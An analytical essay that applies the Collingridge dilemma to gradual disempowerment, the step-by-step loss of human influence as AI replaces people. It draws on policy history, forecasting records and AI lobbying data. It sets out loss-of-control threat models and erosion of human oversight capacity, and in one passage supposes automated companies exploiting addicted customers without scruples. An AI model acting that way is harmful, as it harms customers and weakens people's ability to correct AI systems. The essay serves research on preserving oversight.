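# When to act against gradual disempowerment: the Collingridge dilemma

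## What are the Collingridge dilemma and gradual disempowerment?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While the technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much of life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology who set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Gradual disempowerment, an idea from January 2025, is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The dilemma applies here because most of these steps are useful on their own, which makes it hard to know which one to object to.

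### The dilemma of control

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions Collingridge started from for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, those effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions are seldom met at the same time. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), Collingridge wrote that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify restraint, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

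The early half of the dilemma is the information problem, in which people know too little to justify or target an intervention. Collingridge called this the "prediction horn". The late half is the power problem, or "control horn", in which people know what is wrong but cannot fix it without unacceptable expense or disruption. The information problem can arise even when people suspect that a technology will do harm, because they may still lack the grounds for restricting it or not know which restriction would help.

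Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Those effects are now well known but hard to change. Some harms were already visible to the early motorists' neighbours, however. On 18 May 1906 the rural district council at Barnstaple, in Devon, resolved that dust from motor vehicles was damaging crops and making the highways dangerous. The responsible minister forwarded the complaint to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars, according to the record of the UK Parliament. The council was right about the dust, but a law that eliminated it would have done nothing about the lead that nobody had foreseen.

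Entrenchment turns the first situation into the second. It is the build-up of investments, habits, dependencies and interests that makes a technology hard to alter or remove. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe technologies that come to depend on one another until each continues on a fixed course. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that entrenchment is political as well as technical, because constituencies form around a technology and want it to continue.

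The dilemma has exceptions. Croy recast it as a formal argument, in which a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late one, when change is too expensive. Croy then denied that these are the only possibilities. Many technologies spend a long time in between, when people can predict some things fairly well and change some things at an acceptable cost. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, points out that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply.

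History supports the moderate reading. Parson observes that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and that control mostly caught up with the harm. He adds that catching up works where the environment can recover, but fails where the damage comes as a sudden collapse or cannot be reversed. Much of the case for worrying about when to act on gradual disempowerment therefore depends on whether its harms would be sudden or irreversible.

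### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that large societal systems such as economies and states serve people tolerably well now, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Two kinds of human influence keep these systems serving people. Explicit influence is what people exert on purpose, chiefly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Implicit influence arises because these systems need human labour and thought to run. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whether or not its constitution requires it. A firm that needs staff must pay them, and must consider that they might refuse an order or report it to a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit influence is easy to overlook because no one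 has ever seen a society without it.

The next step in the argument is a prediction that if AI takes over the labour and the thinking, people will lose the implicit influence that came with them. Earlier machines displaced people from particular tasks but left others for them to move to. AI that could compete with people across nearly the whole range of mental work would leave far fewer. People's explicit controls would weaken too, though less directly. Consumers can influence an economy only as far as they have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. Votes bind a government most firmly when it needs the voters' cooperation. Culture depends on people in a different way. Stories, fashions and beliefs have always needed human minds to make them and pass them on, which set some limit to how far they could drift from anything people could use or bear, but AI can now make them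 and pass them on too.

Kulveit and colleagues add that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Suppose a company profits from customers who cannot stop using its product. Human employees will exploit this as far as their skill and scruples allow. An automated company would be more skilled, and it would have scruples only if somebody had built them in.

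Losses in one system then spread to others. Economic power brings influence over laws and over what people read and watch, and laws and opinions in turn shape the economy. People ordinarily use one system to correct another. Those harmed by markets turn to the state, and those harmed by the state turn to the press, the courts or protest. If all the systems come to depend less on people at about the same time, these remedies fail too. The argument ends with people unable to command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes and, in the extreme case, unable to secure their own survival, which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe.

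Gradual disempowerment does not require a hostile AI at any step. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says the risk may remain even if every effort to keep AI systems from scheming or seeking power succeeds, because people have incentives to hand over control voluntarily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a series of local delegations that compound, many of them rational for whoever makes them. For example, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military commanders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems will conclude, one after another, that the machines should take over, even though none of these commanders decides that humans should lose control of war.

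Some links in this chain are weaker than others. Few dispute that societies depend on human work and that this gives workers some leverage. That AI will remove this dependence is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios as a group assume uninterrupted technological progress. Perhaps the most doubtful link is the one from implicit influence to explicit influence, such as voting. Retired people do little paid work but have considerable influence on elections, which suggests that votes can still matter when the voters don't work. But they vote in countries where the state still needs most of the adult population, and nobody has observed how much votes matter where the state needs hardly anyone. 80,000 Hours reports continuing disagreement about how serious the problem is.

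### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which would differ greatly in what people living through them notice. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, although their material condition may hold steady or improve. In absolute disempowerment, they become worse off in their own terms, possibly to the point of struggling to meet basic needs.

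People can become richer even as their share of total income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to ordinary people. AI then raises the total to 1,000, and people receive 120. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 12. Few of them would complain, and a government that tracked only household income would count this as a success. But producers would now decide what to make mainly according to how the other 88 per cent is spent. If that spending then tripled the price of land and energy, people could afford less of both than they could at the start, despite their doubled incomes. Their relative loss would have become an absolute one.

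In a 2025 interview, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered the English aristocracy as a precedent for relative disempowerment. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, and could see what was happening around them. Yet when a vast new source of wealth arose, they mostly did not share in it. The precedent is mild, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people and the country still needed human beings.

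The distinction also applies to the state. Citizens might lose control of a government that still provides them with excellent services, or that government might also begin to neglect them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, compares this prospect to rentier states, countries that live on income from oil or other resources and so have little need of their citizens' work. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This claim is too sweeping, because Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a lot of their oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government. That looks like relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment, whereas Venezuela is closer to having both.

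### Where the two ideas meet

Timing matters more if people can't regain the influence they give up, and Kulveit and colleagues think they might not be able to. The version of their paper in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, refers to an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence". The word "effectively" allows for a recovery that is possible in principle but not in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the idea more exact by scoring people's effective agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence) and treating permanence separately. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have also lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. A population with a high score might therefore be losing its means of recovery without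 noticing, while one with a low score might still be able to recover.

Kulveit and colleagues never mention Collingridge, so treating gradual disempowerment as an instance of his dilemma is an interpretation. They come close to making the connection themselves, though. They warn that the process may undermine society's usual means of correcting its course, which is a form of the power problem, and that it may bring harms people cannot easily recognise in advance, which is the information problem.

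The dilemma fits gradual disempowerment less well than it seems to, because it assumes a technology with an early stage and a late one, while AI replaces people at a different pace in every trade and office. A software company may have handed over most of its programming before the local court has handed over anything. So "early" and "late" have to refer to particular systems, and a society can be at both stages at once. The harm is also less of a surprise than lead in petrol was, since researchers have described it in outline beforehand. But they cannot yet say how likely it is, how fast it would come, or which restrictions would prevent it.

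Gradual disempowerment is also a harder case than any of Collingridge's because it puts at risk the ability to correct mistakes at all. A parliament that wanted lead out of petrol had to overcome oil companies, car makers and the habits of motorists, but it still answered to voters who breathed the air. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an erosion of the capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them. For the same reason, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for enacting its tax before governments come to depend on revenue from AI and lose their motive for passing it.

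The late stage may not bring the knowledge that Collingridge expected. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that as AI takes on more of military command, operations will grow so opaque and complex that people cannot meaningfully oversee them. If that happened, people who had waited for clear evidence would have less of it than when they began. Gradual disempowerment also belongs to two of the kinds of risk that, in Parson's survey of past risks, societies have found hardest to manage: those that depend strongly on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities.

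Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless hold that intervention is still possible. They ask for, among other things, early warning indicators, which are measurements meant to show that people are losing influence while they can still reverse the loss. Such indicators would address the dilemma by revealing the harm while the means of control still work. During that time, both of Collingridge's conditions would hold.

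## Does waiting bring the knowledge that early action lacks?

People who wait to act against gradual disempowerment might still not know what is wrong, although the dilemma implies that they would. To act well, they would need to know whether they are losing influence, what is causing the loss, and which measure would reduce it. Waiting helps much more with some of these than with others.

Waiting helps most with finding out whether people are losing influence. As AI takes over more work, each year adds data on wages, tax revenues and the number of people in public offices. Even these data can mislead, because rising incomes can hide relative disempowerment.

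The mechanism is harder to learn by waiting, because many other things change at the same time. Suppose a government pays less attention to its voters in 2035 than it did in 2025. AI may have made it less dependent on them, but the parties may also have found richer donors, or voters may have stopped turning out. Observing the same country for longer would not separate these causes, but comparing countries that adopted AI at different speeds might, if some were slow enough to serve as a contrast.

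People learn which measures would help mainly by trying them. A government that waits ten years to tax AI, or to reserve certain decisions for human officials, will know much more about AI by then, but it will know little about how the tax or the rule works unless another government has tried it.

The results of such trials can also be hard to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes conditional questions, about what will happen if something else does, from causal ones. Suppose workers keep a larger share of national income in countries that tax AI than in countries that don't. The tax may have caused this, or those countries may have passed it because their workers were already powerful. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found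 that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is now studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on, which they can't do with a real country.

### How societies have managed past risks

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the dilemma with several decades of experience. He examined how far each kind of risk had met Collingridge's two conditions, knowledge and control, and found three types that industrial democracies had managed fairly well.

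In the easiest type, the technology may be new but the way it does harm is familiar. An engineer who knows what fuel a power station burns can predict much of what it will emit, even without having seen it. Parson quotes estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after the authorities had tightened controls. Regulators of such risks often lose the early arguments, but their position improves as the industry grows, because its harm becomes harder to dismiss and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it.

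Civil nuclear power succeeded for a different reason. Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology, since serious accidents are rare and result from complicated chains of failure that nobody can fully analyse in advance. Yet the one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, released so little radiation that it is projected to cause no deaths. Parson attributes the record to the technology being unusually easy to control. There are few plants, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone disputes that a meltdown would be terrible. Engineers could therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure they were guarding against.

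The remaining success concerns dangers from scientific research itself. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms, might produce something that spread disastrously. Other experts disagreed, and nobody could calculate the odds. Scientists paused the work, assessed the danger and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. They could do this because they were a small, closely connected group that depended on public funding. Parson concedes that the good outcome may have been due to good management or just luck.

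Societies did much worse when someone discovered a new way in which a familiar product did harm. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in wide use when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 that chlorine from them could destroy the ozone layer. Such claims are uncertain at first, and firms whose products are threatened add their doubts to those of honest sceptics. Parson concludes that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

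The ozone case is also evidence against waiting to learn. Molina and Rowland used chemistry to find the mechanism of ozone depletion about a decade before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Official estimates of future ozone loss fell in the years between, so a government that followed the latest science would have relaxed at the wrong moment. *Learning about ozone depletion*, a review of the photochemistry, uses the case to show how scientific learning can mislead policy makers, particularly when researchers combine a few observations with simplified models of a complex system. Models of how AI affects a whole society would have the same weakness.

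Another difficult type of risk depends mostly on how people respond to a technology. Smartphones affect road safety and adolescents' social lives, but nobody could have inferred these effects from the device before people owned one. Restrictions then have to apply to behaviour, which is harder to monitor than a factory and which people are more likely to see as their own business.

The last type is technology with no clear boundary. Parson puts AI in this group, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and cloning. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule written for the name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, scientists made small advances that the wording didn't cover.

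Parson's typology is a set of reasoned comparisons, and nobody has tested whether it predicts how new risks will turn out. He sorted the cases after the event, chose most of them from environmental, health and safety policy, and says that the types overlap. The typology is still useful for gradual disempowerment because he explains what made each type easy or hard, and one can check whether the same conditions hold.

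### Where gradual disempowerment falls

A town council might buy an AI system to draft its planning decisions. The software is the same whether a planning officer reads every draft and rejects some or signs them all unread, and whether the council keeps the officer or abolishes the post. An inspector who examined only the software would learn almost nothing about who had lost influence. As with the smartphone, the harm depends on what people do after the technology arrives.

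Parson expects such risks to cause most concern when they involve familiar dilemmas, such as a benefit now against a harm later, or one person's gain at others' expense. Replacing workers can involve both. A firm that automates saves on wages this year, while its employees' loss of bargaining power comes later and falls mostly on other people. If its competitors automate too, it has little choice. More knowledge would not remove that pressure, because a manager who understood the whole process could still have to match a rival's prices.

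The breadth of the term "AI" adds to the problem, since it covers spam filters, translation programs and software agents that run a company's purchasing. A law that applied to all AI would needlessly burden the makers of spam filters, while one that applied only to the largest models could miss a smaller model that had replaced a purchasing clerk.

Gradual disempowerment also resembles the CFC case in that its central mechanism, the loss of implicit influence, was only recently added to the list of dangers from AI, and the companies that sell AI have reasons to doubt it. But the mechanism is less novel than ozone chemistry was, because political scientists have long studied something similar in rentier states. So people already have some of the knowledge that others propose to wait for.

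AI shares one feature with civil nuclear power. A few companies train the most capable models in large data centres that governments can find, which gives governments some control over development. They have much less control over the use of AI in millions of workplaces, where most of the replacement would happen, and there is no near-universal agreement about the danger, as there is about a meltdown. Gradual disempowerment therefore has most of the features that made past risks hard to manage and few of those that made them easy. Most importantly, its damage does not accumulate in a form everybody recognises as damage, which is what made waiting useful with coal smoke.

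### How knowledge could get worse with time

The dilemma rests on the unstated assumption that the people who judge a technology stay the same while evidence accumulates. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt compare this outlook to that of an engineer studying a machine tool from the outside. But AI also affects the people who would judge it, and by the time they had more evidence, they might have different standards or less skill at interpreting that evidence.

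New technologies have changed moral standards before. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, give the example of equipment that keeps the heart and lungs working in brain-dead patients. It made organ donation easier and also changed how doctors and patients think about the ethics of ending life. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied a change of this kind at an early stage. They examined how people gave privacy new meanings while arguing about it in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera.

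If values change in this way, a later generation may know more about a technology's effects but judge them by standards the technology helped to form. People who had never seen a council overrule its planning software might not think anything had been lost. A survey that found them content would not show whether they had lost nothing or no longer valued what they had lost.

*Glass Half Empty*, an essay on privacy law, draws the opposite lesson from the same spectacles. It argues that the law should lag behind technology because people's first resistance to something new is partly instinctive. Writing, cameras and email would all have looked like alarming extensions of memory, and people adapted to them. This is a good objection to treating every change of values as a corruption, since people who have lived with a technology may understand it better. It is less reassuring about political influence,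 because people who got used to cameras could still pass laws about where others may point them, but if they got used to having no say, they might be unable to regain it after changing their minds.

Kudina and Verbeek observed how people talked about a single product, which few of them ever owned. They found that talk about a new device can give an old value new meanings. The conclusion that people would come to accept their own loss of influence goes beyond this evidence and rests on an analogy.

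Delegation may also erode the expertise people need to notice a loss and contest it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a causal chain that starts once governments rely on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). AI systems that select information to hold attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, structural problems. Officials respond to the crises, and because human deliberation is slow, they hand more decisions to AI. Analysts who studied long-term problems leave, or their agencies move them to emergency work. Fewer people then understand the decisions well enough to challenge them, which gives officials a reason to delegate even more. Citizens still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, but the real decisions are made elsewhere. Sahoo argues that people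 could no longer reverse this shift by the time they could see it.

If the chain holds, waiting reduces people's ability to learn all three of the things they need to know. Sahoo puts the central step into an equation, which in words is:

Next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

"Capacity" means the ability of human institutions to contest and change what AI recommends. If officials delegate half of their decisions and leave their capacity unused, they lose 13 per cent of it every year and have about a quarter left after ten years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these rates, 40 to 50 years with slower ones, and 8 to 12 years with faster ones.

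Sahoo's equation has no term for training, recruitment, reform or anything else that could raise capacity. The irreversible loss in all three scenarios therefore follows from how Sahoo wrote the equation, although Sahoo treats it as a robust finding.

The evidence for the rates is weak too. Sahoo claims that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice, citing a 2009 article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A test against the United States federal budget reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, but it also puts prevention at 86 per cent of all federal spending in 2007, which is impossible in a budget of well over $2 trillion. AI was not allocating that money, so even correct figures could show only that crises crowd out prevention.

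The chain is therefore a plausible argument without a reliable timetable. Studies of skill loss among people who rely on AI give firmer support to one link, but they concern individuals, and a government can hire new experts when its existing ones lose their skills. It is unclear whether the government would notice that it needed to.

### How good early knowledge of AI has been

The case for waiting also depends on how little people know at the start, which past forecasts about AI can partly test. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated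 it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
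| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
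| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The same forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

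The most prominent predictions about work, by contrast, have tended to expect change too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims about AI, and had settled five of them by September 2026. The one that came true was about a capability, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four that failed were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 per cent of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five claims chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they fit Todd's results in that people underestimated what AI could do, while some of the most confident forecasters expected workplaces to change too soon.

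For gradual disempowerment, how fast workplaces change matters more than how fast AI abilities improve, because people lose influence when AI replaces them, not when it passes a test. Slow adoption leaves more time to act. But when abilities arrive years ahead of schedule, many employers could suddenly adopt at once what has been available for some time.

A short wait improved some of this knowledge. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also missed that on a test where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Others were still surprised. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI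 forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of that year.

These are also the easiest things to learn about AI, because they can be read from test scores and company accounts. A forecaster who predicted all of them correctly would still not know whether a government that could run without most of its citizens would keep listening to them.

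### Learning sooner by simulating the future

Experiments might supply some of that missing knowledge before the technology spreads. Rahwan and his co-authors propose "science fiction science" as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers place volunteers in simulations of a technology that does not yet exist, vary its features or the rules governing it, and measure what the volunteers do.

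Rahwan and colleagues' best-known example is about driverless cars. From 2016 they asked people whom such a car should save when it cannot avoid a collision. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they wanted cars that protected the passengers. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. Rahwan and colleagues credit this research with informing policy recommendations and later legislation, but acknowledge that the influence of such work is generally hard to assess.

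Other experiments come closer to disempowerment. In one, volunteers obeyed a robot boss whose decisions came from experimenters watching through cameras. In others, people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. The results suggest that whether people defer to a machine depends a lot on whether it has a position of authority.

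Such experiments can go wrong in several ways. Volunteers may be bad at imagining how they would behave in an unfamiliar future. The real technology may differ from the simulated one. Some 20 years ago, for example, studies asked how people felt about enhancing their minds with nanotechnology, which then developed in other directions. Society may also change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

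Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose technologies that are nearly ready, with moderate effects that appear quickly. They warn that effects which unfold over years or generations do not fit into an experiment, and that the most ambitious, civilisation-changing AI scenarios are hard to test. Gradual disempowerment has both problems. Computer simulations can cover longer periods and larger groups, but their results depend on the behaviour researchers program into them, as the missing term in Sahoo's equation illustrates.

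Researchers could still follow the advice to study narrower applications by testing single steps of the process. They could ask working planning officers to decide a series of cases with an AI adviser that occasionally makes serious mistakes, and count how many of those mistakes the officers catch in the first week and in the tenth. Half of the officers could write down their own decision before seeing the adviser's. If that half caught more mistakes, a council would have some evidence, before it abolished any posts, for making this step a rule. The experiment could not show whether councils would keep the rule once neighbouring towns had dropped it to save money.

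## What makes late action so hard?

A government that knew exactly how AI was reducing people's influence might still be unable to stop it. This is the power problem, and it arises because any successful technology becomes entrenched to some degree. Gradual disempowerment adds another difficulty, because people would be losing the votes, strikes, taxes and skills that reformers rely on.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

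Collingridge's account begins with technologies that are adapted to one another, as cars and leaded petrol were. In early engines, fuel under high pressure tended to ignite too soon, a problem called knocking. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, which presents the work of the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, describes three remedies. Carmakers could keep the pressure low (as Ford did in the 1908 Model T), develop smaller engines that ran on better fuel, or use an additive. The engineer Thomas Midgley began testing additives in about 1916, according to Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol*, and the industry settled on one that contained lead. Carmakers then built the higher-compression engines that leaded petrol allowed, and refiners planned their production around those engines. Each decision made sense given the others, but together they made it expensive to return to petrol without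 lead.

Competition can narrow the options further. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge saw rival firms stop looking for alternatives once everyone expected the same future, because they were competing to reach it first. If every software company believes that its customers want fewer clerks, the companies will compete over how many clerks they can remove, and none may develop software that makes clerks better at their work.

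Experts also become attached to a technology, particularly when a few of them dominate a field. Robert Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead from the 1930s, and the safe exposure limit based on his findings turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe problem". The problem was worse because the industry had more research money than its critics, and because secrecy rules can protect important facts from criticism. Official inquiries can have the same weakness if their question is too narrow. After workers who made the lead additive died in the 1920s, the US Public Health Service appointed a committee to study the health effects of leaded petrol. Kovarik notes in *ETHYL*, a history of the dispute, that the committee did not investigate alternative fuels, although reports described their widespread use.

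Collingridge's most original mechanism is the hedging circle, in which building supply to meet a forecast demand helps create that demand. In his main example, electricity planners thought a shortage would be the most costly mistake, so they built enough power stations to meet generous forecasts. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more, which seemed to confirm the forecasts. A forecast also limits what people think of building. According to an interview in Grist, forecasters in the 1970s expected demand to grow by 6 or 7 per cent a year. At 7 per cent, demand would be more than five times as high after 25 years, and only a huge programme of nuclear plants seemed able to meet it. Marvel and May add in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* that many energy forecasts exist to further a political or social agenda. But demand fell far short of the 1970s forecasts, so consumers do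 not always use whatever suppliers are prepared to build.

A similar circle could form around data centres. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, say that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, betting that more computing power will keep improving AI. The owner of a half-empty data centre has already paid for it and loses little by selling the spare capacity cheaply. Low prices would make it worthwhile to replace people in jobs where AI had previously cost too much.

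Large scale also makes mistakes expensive to correct. Collingridge looked for four signs of it: long construction times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power stations, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Data centres have most of these features, but the software that runs in them does not look entrenched to its users. A council could cancel its contract for planning software at the end of the year, but a lack of planning officers to take the work back would stop it.

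### How a small lead can become permanent

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how one technology can drive out another even when neither is better at the start. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In a summary of Arthur's work, Pearson (2016) lists four reasons for this. Producers' costs fall as they make more, producers and users learn from experience, people choose what they expect others to choose, and many products are more useful when others have them too.

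To see how the model works, suppose two kinds of planning software are on sale. One advises an officer, who makes the decision, and the other decides by itself. Half of all councils value the advisory kind at 10 points and the automatic kind at 6. The other half value them the other way round. Each sale of either kind adds one point to that kind's value for later buyers. Councils buy one at a time, in random order.

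At first each council buys the kind it prefers, but eventually chance puts one kind five sales ahead. If that is the automatic software, its five extra points outweigh the four-point preference of the councils that wanted advice, so they buy it too, and from then on nobody chooses the advisory kind. On average, one kind or the other gets this lead after only 25 sales.

Reversing the outcome takes a larger subsidy the later someone tries, which is an example of the power problem. When the automatic software is five sales ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than one point is enough to win back the councils that would rather have advice. When it is 100 sales ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 96 points.

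The better technology may also lose. Suppose that each sale of the advisory software adds two points to its value, because officers' corrections help its makers improve it. If the first five buyers all happen to prefer the automatic kind, which has a 1 in 32 chance, nobody ever buys the advisory kind. After 100 sales, the advisory kind would have been worth 210 points to the councils that prefer it, but they have automatic software worth 106 to them instead.

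Arthur's result depends on returns that keep increasing. If the benefit from other people's purchases stopped at three points, it could never outweigh a preference of four, and both kinds would survive. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis also disputed the most famous example of an inferior technology winning, the QWERTY keyboard. They found little good evidence that its rival was faster. The model therefore shows that a society can get stuck with a worse technology, but not how often this happens.

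For gradual disempowerment, competition between AI and people matters more than competition between two AI products, and AI gains much more from wider use than people do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. A developer can also use what it learns from one customer to improve the product for all of them, while what a planning officer learns at work mostly improves one planning office. People can therefore begin with an advantage over AI in many jobs and still lose it as AI spreads.

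The customers may also be unable to control how the technology improves. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) discusses robots that run on general AI models and observes that the companies supplying the models and computing power can hold most of the control, while the social effects appear in warehouses and factories elsewhere. A local government might see workers lose bargaining power but have no authority over the company whose decisions led to it. Liu adds that much of this remains a possibility, because most such robots are still in research, trials or early commercial use.

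### How policies and industries gain defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the idea of increasing returns to politics. People who benefit from a new policy organise to protect their benefits, and they can then use their political strength to obtain rules that make them stronger still. Markets sometimes correct such advantages by driving inefficient firms out of business, but bad laws don't face that kind of competition.

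Pierson's study of pensions under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher shows how a program becomes harder to cut as it ages. Both leaders wanted to reduce the welfare state. Britain's earnings-related state pension had begun only in 1978, so few people had retired on it, and Thatcher's government cut it sharply in 1986. Reagan's government proposed deep cuts to Social Security in 1981 but soon abandoned them. The American program dated from 1935, and pensioners and people close to retirement had planned their lives around it. Replacing it with private savings would also have made one generation of workers pay for both their parents' pensions and their own.

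AI could gain defenders in the same way. Pension funds hold shares in AI companies, towns collect taxes from data centres, and firms that have replaced staff with AI would have to hire and train new people if they gave it up. These groups might oppose a law that would cost them money, even if they dislike AI or don't want it to spread further.

The companies that sell AI have already begun to spend heavily on politics. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked groups ahead of the US elections of November 2026. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general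 election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws.

The money achieved little in contested races. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, but most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, for a Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI committees together with cryptocurrency companies, which spent more. The side these industries supported had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the following morning.

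The committees seem to have noticed the public mood before the vote. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal spending records that the two main AI networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and the largest network was spending mostly in safe seats.

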